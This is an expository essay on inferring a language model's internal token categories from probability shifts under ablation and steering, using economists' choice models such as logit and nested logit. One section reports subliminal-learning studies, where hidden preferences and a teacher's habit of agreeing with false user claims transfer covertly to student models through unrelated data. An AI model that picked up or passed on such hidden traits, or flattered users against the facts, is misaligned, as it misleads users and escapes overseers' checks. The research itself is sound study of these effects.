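# Inferring a model's internal categories from how options gain and lose share under intervention

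## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities must add up to one, so when one token loses probability, others must gain it. Researchers who study how these models work often alter part of the computation to see how the probability of a particular answer changes. The probabilities of other answers change too, and the pattern of these changes may show which answers the model treats as the same kind of thing. Economists have studied a similar problem for half a century. They look at what buyers switch to when a product gets worse or disappears, and use this as evidence about which products are alike.

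In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, a prompt close to "The capital of China is", after three examples of other countries and their capitals. The model put 97% of its probability on "Beijing". They then switched off a group of internal features tied to China, and Beijing fell out of the top five answers while Madrid came first.

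If the share had gone to Shanghai instead, one would guess that the change had left China in place and damaged whatever represents the request for a capital. Deng and colleagues saw something close to this when they switched off features tied to capital cities and Shanghai rose to just behind Beijing. Madrid's rise suggests the reverse, that the change damaged the representation of China and left the request for a capital intact. If every other token had grown in proportion to the share it already had, we could infer little from the result, because the output formula produces exactly that pattern whenever one score drops and the rest stay the same.

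Although Madrid gained the most, it may not be the city closest to Beijing in the model's categories. An intervention can withdraw an option or remove a feature that several options share, and these have opposite effects on similar options. If a bakery closes, the bakery next door gains customers, but if wheat flour is banned, both bakeries lose them. Similarly, if the features tied to China supported Shanghai as well as Beijing, removing them would lower both cities' shares, and the gains would go to places that didn't depend on those features.

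### From activations to shares

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which compute in a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a long list of numbers for every position in the text and hands on a revised list. These lists are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the final position, a vector $\lambda$, to score the candidates for the next token. For each token $i$ it also stores a vector $\gamma_i$ of the same length, the token's output vector. The token's score, or logit, is the inner product of the two: multiply them entry by entry and add up the results. Softmax then turns logits into shares by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

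$$P(i)=\frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)},\qquad u_i=\lambda^\top\gamma_i .$$

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) starts from the inner-product form, which is also used in transformer attention and in models that match images to captions. The temperature $\tau$, which whoever runs the model can choose, controls how sharply the shares favour the top score.

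Three tokens with logits 5, 3 and 1 get shares of about 87%, 12% and 2% at a temperature of one. At a temperature of two, the shares are about 67%, 24% and 9%. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's share approaches 100%. At very high temperatures, the shares become nearly equal across the vocabulary.

Adding the same number to every logit changes nothing, since the extra factor cancels. Only gaps between logits matter, and the ratio of two shares depends on one gap alone:

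$$\frac{P(i)}{P(j)}=\exp\!\left(\frac{u_i-u_j}{\tau}\right).$$

In the example, the first token is about 7.4 times as likely as the second at a temperature of one. This ratio would stay the same if the third token's logit rose to 10 and that token took most of the probability.

### Ways of changing a model from the inside

An internal intervention is a deliberate change to a model's activations or weights, made to see how its output changes. Ablation removes a component or feature, usually by setting it to zero. The features often come from a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a separate network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large set. Deng and colleagues used a set of 16,384 directions at each layer. They also turned features up, to a chosen fraction of the highest activation they had recorded. They got the model to answer a question about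 China's capital with "Abuja" by switching off features for China and turning up features for Nigeria.

Steering adds a chosen direction, the steering vector, to a model's activations. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes the usual practice as keeping the direction fixed and adjusting how far to push along it. Concept erasure instead changes the trained model so that it can no longer produce a given concept, whatever the prompt.

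None of these methods guarantees that only the intended thing will change. Park and colleagues describe what a perfectly clean intervention to change male to female would do for the prompt "He is my". The share on "father" would move to "mother", and the share on "friend", which carries no gender, would stay the same. This is very far from proportional, because a large share of the probability would move and "friend" would get none of it.

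### The same formula in economics

The economist Daniel McFadden arrived at the softmax formula while modelling choices such as whether to travel by car, bus or subway. He called the result the conditional logit model, and set it out as McFadden (1972), in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2000), in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden*, explains the construction. Each traveller picks the alternative with the highest utility. Utility has a part $v_i$ that people with the same observed characteristics have in common, and a part $\varepsilon_i$ that is peculiar to the individual and invisible to the economist. If the invisible parts are independent draws from a particular bell-like distribution with a long right tail, the Gumbel distribution, then the fraction of travellers who choose alternative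 $i$ is

$$P(i)=\frac{\exp(\sigma v_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\sigma v_j)} .$$

The parameter $\sigma$ gets smaller as the unobserved parts of the utilities get more spread out. If $\sigma$ is $1/\tau$ and the utilities are logits, the formula is softmax with temperature $\tau$. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that adding a separate Gumbel draw, multiplied by the temperature, to each logit and taking the token with the highest total gives exactly the softmax probabilities.

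Economists observe choices and have to infer utilities from them, typically by assuming that $v_i$ depends on things like travel time and cost and then finding the weights that make the observed choices most likely. A model's logits can be recorded directly in a single run. In a study of twelve models choosing among investment portfolios, Buchanan and Foster used the logits of the open-weight models. For proprietary models, whose internals are hidden, they had to sample many choices and estimate from those, as one would with people.

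The randomness also means something different. For McFadden, each traveller's choice is settled, and the probabilities describe what the economist doesn't know. In a language model, the randomness enters at the last step, when software draws a token using noise that is independent across candidate tokens by construction. Economists often represent the similarity of two products by letting the unobserved parts of their utility vary together. That isn't possible within a single run of a language model, so any similarity between tokens has to appear in the logits and in how they move when something upstream changes.

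### Luce's axiom and the two buses

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce had reached the same family of models in 1959 from a different starting point. He assumed that, in choice behaviour, the ratio of two options' shares does not depend on which other options are present, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). As McFadden (1976) recounts in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, this implies that each option has a positive value and that its share is its value divided by the sum of the values of all available options. This formula, Luce's rule, becomes softmax when each option's value is the exponential of its logit, and Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, treat the two as equivalent.

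Under IIA, removing an option doesn't change the ratios among the remaining options' shares, so each of those shares must grow by the same percentage. This is called proportional substitution, and it means no remaining option can be a closer replacement for the removed one than any other.

The economist Gerard Debreu objected in 1960 that people don't behave this way when some of the options are nearly the same. His own example involved a Debussy quartet and two performances of a Beethoven symphony under different conductors, but the better-known version uses buses. Half of a town's commuters drive and half take a blue bus. The company then adds a second bus, identical except that it is red. Under IIA, the odds between car and blue bus stay at one to one, and the two buses must have equal shares, so each option gets a third. This means a third of the drivers switch to the bus, even though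 the new bus differs only in color. A more sensible prediction is that half still drive and a quarter take each bus. Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, works through the general case and notes that if the extra bus shortens the wait or frees up seats, drivers might well switch, and the IIA prediction could be reasonable.

The bus example is closer to the Beijing one when run in reverse. Suppose we start with the sensible shares, half for cars and a quarter for each bus, and then the blue bus is cancelled. Its riders should all switch to the red bus, raising its share to a half. Proportional substitution would send two thirds of them to cars.

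More options make the error worse. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, describe someone who chooses a bus over a train 60% of the time when there is one of each. If there are three buses that differ only in colour, and the person doesn't care about colour, they might still take the train 40% of the time and each bus 20%. Luce's rule, applied to the original odds of three to two, would cut the train's share to 18%. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, give a similar example with words. They imagine guessing someone's favourite pet from "dog" and "cat" at even odds, then adding "feline" to the list. Under IIA, the chance of "dog" drops from a half to a third, although dogs are no less popular.

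Debreu's objection concerns people, and it doesn't make softmax wrong as a description of a model's last step. With the logits held fixed, softmax obeys IIA by arithmetic. But changing the prompt or the activations makes the model compute new logits, so the odds between two old options can change. Buchanan and Foster found such changes across prompts. Any information about grouping has to come from these departures from proportion.

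### What a "category" could be

The word can mean at least three different things when the options are tokens.

Two tokens $i$ and $j$ may have similar output vectors, $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$. Changing the final activation by $\Delta$ changes their logits by $\Delta^\top\gamma_i$ and $\Delta^\top\gamma_j$. If the vectors are nearly equal, these changes are nearly equal for any $\Delta$, so the tokens rise and fall together and hardly take share from each other, unlike the two buses. Anyone with the weights can measure this similarity without running an experiment.

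Tokens may also share a feature that the model uses to compute its answer. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) lists SAE features that are active on the word "London". One is most active on Paris, Berlin, Tokyo, Madrid and Nairobi, which are all national capitals. Another is most active on Toronto, Chicago, Atlanta, Mumbai and Denver, none of which is a national capital. So a token can belong to several groups, and which group matters will depend on which feature the model uses for a given prompt. A feature's label is weak evidence of what the feature does. Deng and colleagues found that none of the components extracted from prompts about Spain had an automatically written description that mentioned Spain. They chose their country components by ablating candidates and checking how the output changed.

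Finally, a model may treat options as interchangeable. Gul and colleagues call two options duplicates if replacing one with the other, in any list of options, leaves the probabilities of the remaining options unchanged. This definition applies to choosers in general and depends only on their behaviour, so inspecting the options can't settle whether they are duplicates. Two buses that differ only in colour are duplicates for a commuter who ignores colour, but may not be for one who cares about it.

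Interchangeability may not divide options into separate groups either. Gul and colleagues imagine a traveller who is indifferent between two destinations, a large airline that flies to both, and two small airlines that each fly to a different one. The two small airlines together duplicate the large one, though neither does alone. The large airline gets three quarters of the choices against either rival alone and half against both, where Luce's rule would predict 60% against both.

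Two options can belong to the same category in one of these senses but not in another, and different experiments test each sense. "Beijing" and "Madrid" may well share a feature for capital cities, but they are not interchangeable answers to a question about China. "Beijing" and "Peking" are much closer to interchangeable. Ablating a feature and seeing which tokens lose share together gives evidence about shared features, while adding or withdrawing an option gives evidence about interchangeability. Steering results are harder to interpret. If a push on the activations raises the shares of both "Madrid" and "Rome", the cause could be a shared feature or two output vectors that happen to point the same way, and one has to compare the vectors before choosing between these explanations.

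## What the output formula allows one to infer

Softmax determines how every share responds to a change in the logits. Some patterns of gain and loss therefore follow from arithmetic, whatever the options mean, while others depend on what the model has computed. To separate the two, suppose a model's options are cat, dog, car and bus, with shares of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 at a temperature of one, and write $s_j$ for the share of option $j$.

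### Changing one option's logit

Suppose someone adds $\delta$ to the logit of option $k$ and touches nothing else. This multiplies that option's term in the softmax formula by $e^{\delta}$ and leaves the other terms as they were. If we scale the terms so that they originally added up to one, they now add up to $1-s_k+s_ke^{\delta}$. Each of the other shares becomes

$$s_j'=\frac{s_j}{1-s_k+s_ke^{\delta}}=s_j\,\frac{1-s_k'}{1-s_k}.$$

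The multiplier on the right is the same for every $j$. It depends only on the old and new shares of the option that changed, so it gives no information about how that option relates to any other.

In the example, lowering cat's logit by 0.98 cuts its share from 0.40 to 0.20. The other three options now divide 0.80 between them instead of 0.60, so each grows by a third. Dog rises to 0.40, car to 0.27 and bus to 0.13. Dog gains half of the share that cat lost because it already held half of the share not held by cat. This gain isn't evidence that the model treats dog as the natural replacement for cat, since "piano" in dog's place with the same logit would have gained just as much.

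Masking an option means setting its logit to minus infinity, as software does when a user bans a token. The same formula applies with $s_k'=0$. If a user bans "Beijing" and "Peking" then ranks first, the user learns that "Peking" was the runner-up, but the result does not show whether the model treats the two names as equivalent.

Under the output formula, changing one option's logit makes the other options gain or lose share in proportion to their current shares, as independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) implies. This holds only while the other logits stay fixed. Shares averaged over many prompts may not change proportionally, even when the shares on each prompt do.

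### Pushing the final activation

Now suppose someone adds a small multiple $t$ of a direction $v$ to the final activation $\lambda$. Every logit changes at once, token $j$'s by $t\,v^\top\gamma_j$. The logarithm of a share is

$$\log s_j=\lambda^\top\gamma_j-\log\sum_k\exp(\lambda^\top\gamma_k).$$

As $t$ grows from zero, the first term changes at the rate $v^\top\gamma_j$. The second changes at the average of $v^\top\gamma_k$ over all tokens, with each token weighted by its share. Subtracting one rate from the other, and multiplying by $s_j$ to get from the logarithm back to the share, gives

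$$\frac{ds_j}{dt}=s_j\,(\gamma_j-\bar\gamma)^\top v,\qquad \bar\gamma=\sum_k s_k\gamma_k .$$

An option gains share if its output vector has a larger component along $v$ than the share-weighted mean $\bar\gamma$ does, and loses share if the component is smaller. So an option can lose share even though the push raised its logit, because the push raised the other options' logits by more on average.

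Because of the factor $s_j$, the same push can change shares by very different amounts depending on where the options start. When only one option's logit falls, that option loses share at a rate of $s_k(1-s_k)$ per unit of logit. This rate is 0.24 for "cat" at a share of 0.40, but only 0.03 for "Beijing" at 0.97. A feature that matters a lot to a confident answer may therefore look unimportant when measured by shares. Park and colleagues encountered an extreme form of this problem. If a model puts all its probability on "father" and "uncle", the shares reflect only differences between those two words, and a small push from male towards female barely changes them.

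Log-odds avoid the problem. For two options $i$ and $j$ the mean vector cancels, which leaves

$$\Delta\log\frac{s_i}{s_j}=t\,(\gamma_i-\gamma_j)^\top v .$$

This relation is exact for a push of any size and doesn't involve the starting shares. *MetaSteer* (2026) derives the same relation for two candidate outputs and notes that the vector $\gamma_i-\gamma_j$ is the same in every prompt. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives a similar linear relation for two opposed concepts, assuming that the model represents concepts as directions.

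Models usually rescale the last layer's activation before taking inner products, and the relation is exact only for a push added after that rescaling. Park and colleagues also warn that a gap between two logits isn't a probability. The odds between "king" and "queen" can stay fixed while both words' shares fall to nearly zero, so one needs to measure the shares as well. A share can also reverse direction as a push grows. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove this for most tokens in a simplified model in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*.

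In the example, suppose the output vectors of cat and dog have entries of 1 and 0.8 along some direction, perhaps one for animals, while car and bus have zero. A push of −1 along it shifts the logits by −1, −0.8, 0 and 0. Multiplying each share by the exponential of its shift gives 0.147, 0.135, 0.20 and 0.10, and dividing by their total, 0.582, gives new shares of 0.25, 0.23, 0.34 and 0.17. Cat loses a good part of its share, as it did when only its own logit fell, but this time dog loses share too. The odds of dog against car fall from 1.5 to 0.67, while those of car against bus stay at two to one.

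The rate formula, applied to the whole push in a single step, would have predicted shares of 0.26, 0.25, 0.33 and 0.16. It correctly predicts the direction of every change but underestimates dog's fall, because the mean shifts towards car and bus as they gain share.

### Pushing an earlier layer

Most interventions happen earlier, while several layers of computation remain. Write the final activation as a function $F$ of the activation $h$ at some earlier layer. For a small push,

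$$F(h+tv)\approx F(h)+t\,Jv,$$

where $J$, the Jacobian, is the matrix that records how fast each entry of the final activation responds to each entry of $h$. The earlier formula then holds with $Jv$ in place of $v$:

$$\frac{ds_j}{dt}\approx s_j\,(\gamma_j-\bar\gamma)^\top Jv .$$

The output vectors are fixed, but $J$ changes with the prompt. A direction tied to animals might lower the logits for cat and dog together when the question is about pets, and leave both unchanged when the question is about spelling. Interventions on earlier layers can therefore reveal something that the stored vectors can't. Four output vectors with thousands of entries each will ordinarily be linearly independent, so for any four logit shifts, some change to the final activation produces them. Whether cat falls with dog, with bus, or alone therefore depends on how the later layers transform the intervention.

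*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the same approximation in a tool called the Jacobian lens. The lens averages $J$ over a thousand prompts, applies the average to an activation and passes the result through the output vectors, which gives a ranked list of the words the activation tends to promote. It uses an average because the Jacobian of a single prompt mixes the activation's general tendency with the particular use that prompt makes of it. Explaining the shares in one experiment, however, requires the Jacobian of the prompt that produced them. The average is relevant to the broader claim that a feature groups certain words wherever it occurs.

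Both versions are only as accurate as the straight-line approximation. In their analysis of the lens, *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) note that the approximation works over a shorter distance where the later computation curves more sharply. In Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, they found that the averaged version's error was smaller at layers closer to the output. Switching off an early feature is often a large change, so the Jacobian may predict the resulting shares poorly. An experimenter can check this by applying half the push. If the log-odds shifts aren't about half as large as they are under the full push, the formula can't be relied on to predict the full push's effect.

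### Which way similar options move

The table shows the two worked cases and an invented third, in which the model recomputed its logits after someone made "cat" less available.

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Bus | Odds, dog to car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.5 |
| Only cat's logit falls | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 1.5 |
| A feature shared by cat and dog weakens | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
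| Cat is less available and the logits change | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 2.1 |

In the last row, dog gains 17 of the 20 points that cat lost. When an option is withdrawn, similar options gain, and they gain more than their proportional share if the model treats them as replacements. When a feature that supports several options is removed, those options lose together. The similarity between cat and dog therefore raises dog's share in the first case and lowers it in the second, so an experimenter who doesn't know which kind of change an intervention made can draw the opposite of the correct conclusion. A large gain for dog could mean that it replaces cat, or that it never depended on the feature that cat lost.

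The rule is less reliable for raw shares. If cat's logit falls by 1, dog's share falls only if dog's logit drops by more than about 0.45. Suppose dog depends on the feature weakly, and its logit drops by 0.3. Dog's share then rises from 0.30 to 0.33 because cat loses so much probability. Car's share rises by half in the same experiment, so the odds of dog against car fall from 1.5 to 1.1, and one can still detect the drop in dog's logit from the log-odds.

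Log-odds need a reference option, and the shares don't determine which one to use. Logit shifts of −1 and −0.8 for the animals and 0 for both vehicles produce the same shares as shifts of 0 and 0.2 for the animals and 1 for both vehicles. One therefore can't tell from the shares whether the intervention took support away from the animals or gave it to the vehicles. Reading the logits directly doesn't settle this either, because adding the same amount to every logit would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Other evidence about the feature, such as which inputs activate it, usually settles the question.

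### Why one intervention can't draw a boundary

A single push gives each option one number, its logit shift, which is known only up to a constant shared by all the options. One can sort the options by this number, but sorting doesn't divide them into groups. The shifts in the example are −1, −0.8, 0 and 0, and a boundary between the first two and the last two looks natural only because the gap there is so clear. If the shifts were evenly spaced, such as −1, −0.7, −0.4 and −0.1, any boundary would be the experimenter's choice.

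Even a clear gap concerns only one direction. A second push, along a direction for words that begin with the letter c, might shift the logits of cat, dog, car and bus by −1, 0, −0.9 and 0. This would group cat with car and dog with bus, whereas the first push grouped cat with dog and car with bus. Either experiment alone would suggest a neat division into two groups, but no single division fits both results.

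Repeating an intervention on the same prompt adds almost no information, because the logits are essentially the same each time. New information has to come from different interventions and prompts. If two options keep moving together across many of them while other options move differently, that is much stronger evidence that the two form a group than one large movement.

The result then depends on which interventions are chosen. Ten interventions on animal features and one on spelling will group cat with dog, while ten on spelling and one on animal features will group cat with car. Taimeskhanov and colleagues avoid this problem in their theory by assuming that each concept is a separate set of tokens, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

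### Whether overlapping output vectors explain the pattern

Suppose cat and dog do lose share together under many interventions. A sceptic could reply that their output vectors are similar, so almost any disturbance would move both, and the experiments only show something already stored in the weights.

Some overlap between output vectors is unavoidable. A model may have tens of thousands of tokens but output vectors with only a few thousand entries, so the vectors can't all be at right angles to one another. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) describes this constraint, the softmax bottleneck, as a limit on the rank of the log-probabilities that a model can produce. However good its earlier layers are, the model can't produce some distributions over the vocabulary. It can still make the right token the most likely one and match its probability as closely as one likes, but it can't completely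 control which other tokens become more likely along with it.

The overlap between two tokens' output vectors gives a benchmark for how much their logits should move together. If one pushes the final activation in many random directions, with none favoured, the correlation between the tokens' logit shifts equals the cosine of the angle between their output vectors. Suppose that this cosine is 0.3, but the shifts correlate at 0.9 when someone ablates a range of features in earlier layers. The later layers must then be turning those ablations into pushes along the direction that the two vectors share, so the correlation reveals something about the model's computation. A correlation near 0.3 would give no reason to look for an explanation beyond overlap.

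Overlap reflects word frequency as well as meaning. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) reports a direction shared by the output vectors that tracks each token's average probability. Pushing along this direction would raise common words relative to rare ones, regardless of meaning. Two words may therefore rise together because both are frequent, so a fair comparison needs control words of about the same frequency.

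#### Token entanglement

Research on subliminal learning, an effect first reported in 2025, provides the most direct tests of what overlap can do. A "teacher" model with some preference, say for owls, writes lists of numbers. A "student" model then trains on those lists and sometimes ends up preferring owls too, even though the lists never mention them.

In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues proposed that certain tokens are entangled, so that raising the probability of one also raises the other's. They attributed this to the softmax bottleneck. They told Qwen-2.5 7B Instruct, a small open-weight model, that it loved owls and asked for its favourite animal. Of the numbers it could have given as an answer, "087" had the highest probability. When they instead told the model that it loved the number 087, "owl" rose from about 1% to become one of the five most likely answers.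 Telling it that it loved 23 raised "cat" from 1% to 90%. The method worked for 12 of the 18 animals they tried.

If that is entanglement, two tokens can rise together without sharing a recognisable category. But a sentence in the prompt affects every layer, so the jump to 90% doesn't show that the output vectors were responsible. To show that, one would have to change only the vectors.

Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, trained a teacher model to favour one token, such as "seven", then trained a student to match the teacher's probabilities on strings of random tokens, leaving "seven" itself out of the comparison. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, the student's probability of producing "seven" on neutral prompts still rose from 0.00007 to about 0.5. The other tokens that rose most were number words such as "eight", "nine" and "six", whose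 output vectors lie close to that of "seven". A push of the final activation along one direction would account for 99.5% of the variance in the logit changes.

Because the training ignored "seven", the changes to the rest of the network didn't depend on that token's output vector. Madl could therefore train one student and then replace the vector with others whose overlap he had chosen in advance. He measured overlap as the cosine with the average of the token's neighbours. Across 27 replacement vectors, the logit tended to rise more when the overlap was greater (the Spearman rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly). Vectors with no overlap leaked no preference. In a version of Pythia about seventeen times larger, the correlation was 0.62.

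The leaked probability stopped rising at the highest overlap. A token whose vector is nearly the same as its neighbours' splits the probability with them, much as a new bus splits passengers with an existing one on the same route. The logit and the share led to different conclusions here, which is another reason to record both.

A second set of experiments kept the output vector fixed and changed the training signal. When Madl also hid the 5, 20 or 100 nearest neighbours of "seven" from the student, the leaked probability fell from 0.49 to 0.33, 0.21 and 0.03. Hiding equal numbers of random tokens of similar frequency changed nothing. So the sceptic is right, in at least one case, that raising the probabilities of a group of tokens can also raise the probability of another token through the output vectors alone.

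Still, the overlap here is far from arbitrary. Number words overlap with each other, and the neighbours of "owl" include "eagle". Madl compared Pythia-410M with a separately trained model of the same design and found that a token's 40 nearest neighbours largely matched between the two, averaging 0.66 on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random tokens scored 0. It seems that training on similar text tends to produce similar neighbourhoods. This kind of overlap is one possible meaning of "category".

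#### Where overlap falls short

Madl's own work also contains a case that overlap doesn't explain. He trained a teacher to agree with users' factual claims even when they were false, and hid words such as "yes", "no", "right" and "wrong" from the student. The student still picked up 63% of the teacher's effect. Also hiding the neighbours of those words reduced this only to 59%, although the same treatment had nearly eliminated the preference for "seven". The behaviour survived in full when he combined the student's internal layers with the original output vectors, but was essentially absent when he combined the original layers with the student's output vectors.

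The role of overlap in ordinary subliminal learning is doubtful too. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* concludes that the effect doesn't require token entanglement across the vocabulary. Its experiments point to a small number of divergence tokens, the places where teachers with different preferences would write different things. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depended heavily on the prompt. They trained students with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model, here in its internal layers. One student of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, and in 13% when tested without a system prompt. The untrained model mentioned them in 9%.

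The student's output vectors $\gamma_j$ were the same in both tests, so overlap can't explain the difference. The change was in $Jv$, so some part of the earlier computation has to respond to the familiar prompt and produce the push that the output vectors then translate into tokens.

Nief and colleagues also report that the effect disappears when all of a model's weights are trained, which seems to conflict with Madl, who trained all of them and saw strong transfer. But Madl's main tests gave the student the teacher's probabilities for nearly every token, while Nief and colleagues gave it only lists of sampled numbers. When Madl switched to lists of numbers, the student still picked up the teacher's favourite digit, and the effect still depended on overlap, but the student's probability for that digit reached only 0.017. He doesn't claim that overlap is the main cause in that setting. *Subliminal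 Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) finds that students copy their teachers' individual activations rather than anything at the level of broad meaning, which is a reason to be cautious about treating any such transfer as evidence of categories.

A single direction may also not be enough to describe the transfer, even if it fitted the preference for "seven" well. *Beyond Owls* (2026) compared students that had picked up learned abilities with a model that had only one trained steering vector added. The vector did as well as some students on the inputs used to fit it, but worse on other inputs. An intervention can therefore reproduce a pattern of shares on one set of prompts and still miss much of what produced that pattern.

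### Four kinds of link, and a trap with longer answers

*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) distinguishes four ways two tokens may be connected: their probabilities may vary together, their output vectors may point in similar directions, an internal activation may contain readable information about the answer, or that activation may control the answer. Velmurugan measured each of these for 18 animals in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, using prompts like those of Zur and colleagues. The tests of control used 256 numbers, and the other three measurements used 1,110.

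The measures didn't change together from the smaller model to the larger one. Animals and numbers varied together only weakly in both models, with average correlations of 0.11 and 0.08, too close to tell apart. The correlation between output vector overlap and how much a number prompt promoted an animal was 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.11 in the larger, so overlap left most of the variation unexplained in both. One could read the animal from the internal activations about equally early in both models.

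The activation at the answer position had much more control over the answer in the large model than in the small one. Velmurugan ran two prompts with different numbers and copied this activation from one run into the other. He then estimated how far each animal's final score followed the copied activation, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). When he made the copy halfway through the layers, the estimate was 0.04 in the small model and 0.77 in the large one. In the small model, the later layers evidently still drew the answer from elsewhere in the prompt, so the change had little effect.

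Comparisons of substitution patterns across models have to allow for differences in when information reaches the answer position. If an experimenter ablates a feature at that position halfway through a small model and no shares move, the feature might be unrelated to the options, or the relevant information might not yet have reached that position. The same ablation in a large model could produce a strong substitution pattern even if both models have the same categories.

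Velmurugan also found that the way numbers are scored and pooled can create a false association between numbers and animals. Llama stores every number of up to three digits as one token, but the Qwen models he tested split longer numbers into single digits. He first scored each number by summing the log-probabilities of its digits, each given the digits before it. Three-digit numbers then showed no positive association with animals in two Qwen models, with correlations of about −0.05 in both. He then tried a common shortcut, dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens, and pooled numbers of one, two and three digits. The correlations rose to 0.10 and 0.23. When he standardised the scores within each length, they fell back to −0.05 and −0.03.

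The shortcut had given each length its own typical score. Lengths that scored higher when an animal prompt promoted numbers also scored higher when number prompts promoted an animal, so the scores were correlated across the three groups of numbers but not within any of them. Interventions can produce a similar error. If a steering vector lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.1 relative to the alternatives, a five-token answer loses 0.5 and a one-token answer loses 0.1, and the long answers will seem to form a category. Dividing by length would fix this artificial case, but it created the false result in Velmurugan's data. He recommends comparing answers of the same length, reporting results separately for each length, or including length in the analysis.

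## Nested and mixed logit as models of grouping

When an option is withdrawn, softmax with fixed logits always divides its share among the remaining options in proportion to their shares, so it can't model passengers of a cancelled blue bus switching mainly to the red one. Economists have two standard formulas that can. Nested logit puts similar options into groups, and options in the same group compete more closely with each other than with options outside it. Mixed logit averages ordinary logits over people with different tastes. It has no groups, but its shares can look as if the options were grouped. This is a problem for anyone studying a language model, because averaging over many prompts may produce groups that no single prompt would show.

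### Choosing a nest, then an option

Nested logit treats a choice as if it had two steps, first picking a group of options, or nest, and then picking one option inside it. In the form that Batley and Daly (2006), in *On the equivalence between elimination-by-aspects and generalised extreme value models*, use, the share of option $i$ in nest $m$ is

$$P(i)=\frac{S_m^{\lambda_m}}{\sum_l S_l^{\lambda_l}}\times\frac{\exp(v_i/\lambda_m)}{S_m},\qquad S_m=\sum_{h\in m}\exp(v_h/\lambda_m).$$

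The first fraction is the probability of the nest, and the second is the probability of the option within it. The nest's dissimilarity parameter, $\lambda_m$, is unrelated to the activation vector $\lambda$ used earlier. It normally lies between zero and one. If it equals one in every nest, the formula is plain softmax. As it approaches zero, the nest's value approaches that of its best member, so in the limit a second identical bus adds nothing to it.

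For two options $i$ and $j$ in the same nest, everything cancels except $\exp((v_i-v_j)/\lambda_m)$. No other option appears in this ratio, so independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) holds within the nest. For an option $k$ in a different nest $l$, the ratio is

$$\frac{P(i)}{P(k)}=\frac{\exp(v_i/\lambda_m)\,S_m^{\lambda_m-1}}{\exp(v_k/\lambda_l)\,S_l^{\lambda_l-1}} .$$

Since $S_m$ sums over the available options in $i$'s nest, removing one of them changes the odds of $i$ against $k$, so IIA fails. Removing an option from a third nest changes neither sum, so the odds stay the same.

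Suppose a traveler chooses among a car, a red bus and a blue bus, all with a utility of zero, and the buses share a nest with $\lambda=0.5$. The bus nest has $S=2$ and a weight of $\sqrt2$, or 1.414, against 1 for the car. The car's share is therefore 0.414, and each bus's share is 0.293. If the blue bus is removed, the weights become equal, and the car and the red bus get half each. The red bus gains 0.207 of the 0.293 that the blue bus lost, or about 71%. Economists call this fraction the diversion ratio from the blue bus to the red one.

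Under plain logit with equal utilities, each option would start with a third of the passengers and the diversion ratio would be 50%. A stricter comparison starts from the nested shares. Proportional substitution would then give the red bus only 41% of the removed option's passengers, because the car is more popular than the red bus.

In this example the diversion ratio equals $2^{-\lambda}$, so a single cancellation is enough to recover $\lambda$. Bierlaire's *Nested logit* gives the buses' combined share as $1/(1+2^{-\lambda})$, which falls from two thirds under plain logit to a half when the buses are perfect substitutes.

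Estimates of $\lambda$ sometimes come out above one. Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit*, cite examples from telephone use and from products sold in bundles. Options in such a nest can raise each other's shares. Suppose $\lambda=2$ and an unpopular option, with $\exp(v/\lambda)=0.1$, competes with one option of weight 1 outside its nest. Its share is about 1%. If a popular option with $\exp(v/\lambda)=1$ joins the nest, the unpopular option's share rises to about 5%, because many more choosers pick from the nest. Withdrawing the popular option would then lower the unpopular one's share, so similar options usually, but not always, gain when one of them is removed.

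#### What a language model would have to do

In the economists' usual derivation, nests come from correlated noise, which a single run of a language model doesn't have. But for any fixed list of options, one can rewrite the nested shares as a softmax in which option $i$ has the logit

$$\frac{v_i}{\lambda_m}-(1-\lambda_m)\log S_m .$$

When $\lambda_m$ is below one, the second term is a penalty that grows as similar options are added to the list. Cancelling the blue bus halves $S_m$, which raises the red bus's logit by $0.5\log 2$, about 0.35, and leaves the car's unchanged. A language model can therefore imitate nested logit only by computing new logits when the list in its prompt changes.

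### Nests defined by behaviour

Researchers usually choose the nests before fitting a nested logit. A researcher studying car buyers might group the cars by brand, body type or country of origin, and each grouping would lead to different conclusions about which cars compete. Kovach and Tserenjigmid show how to define the nests from the buyers' choices instead.

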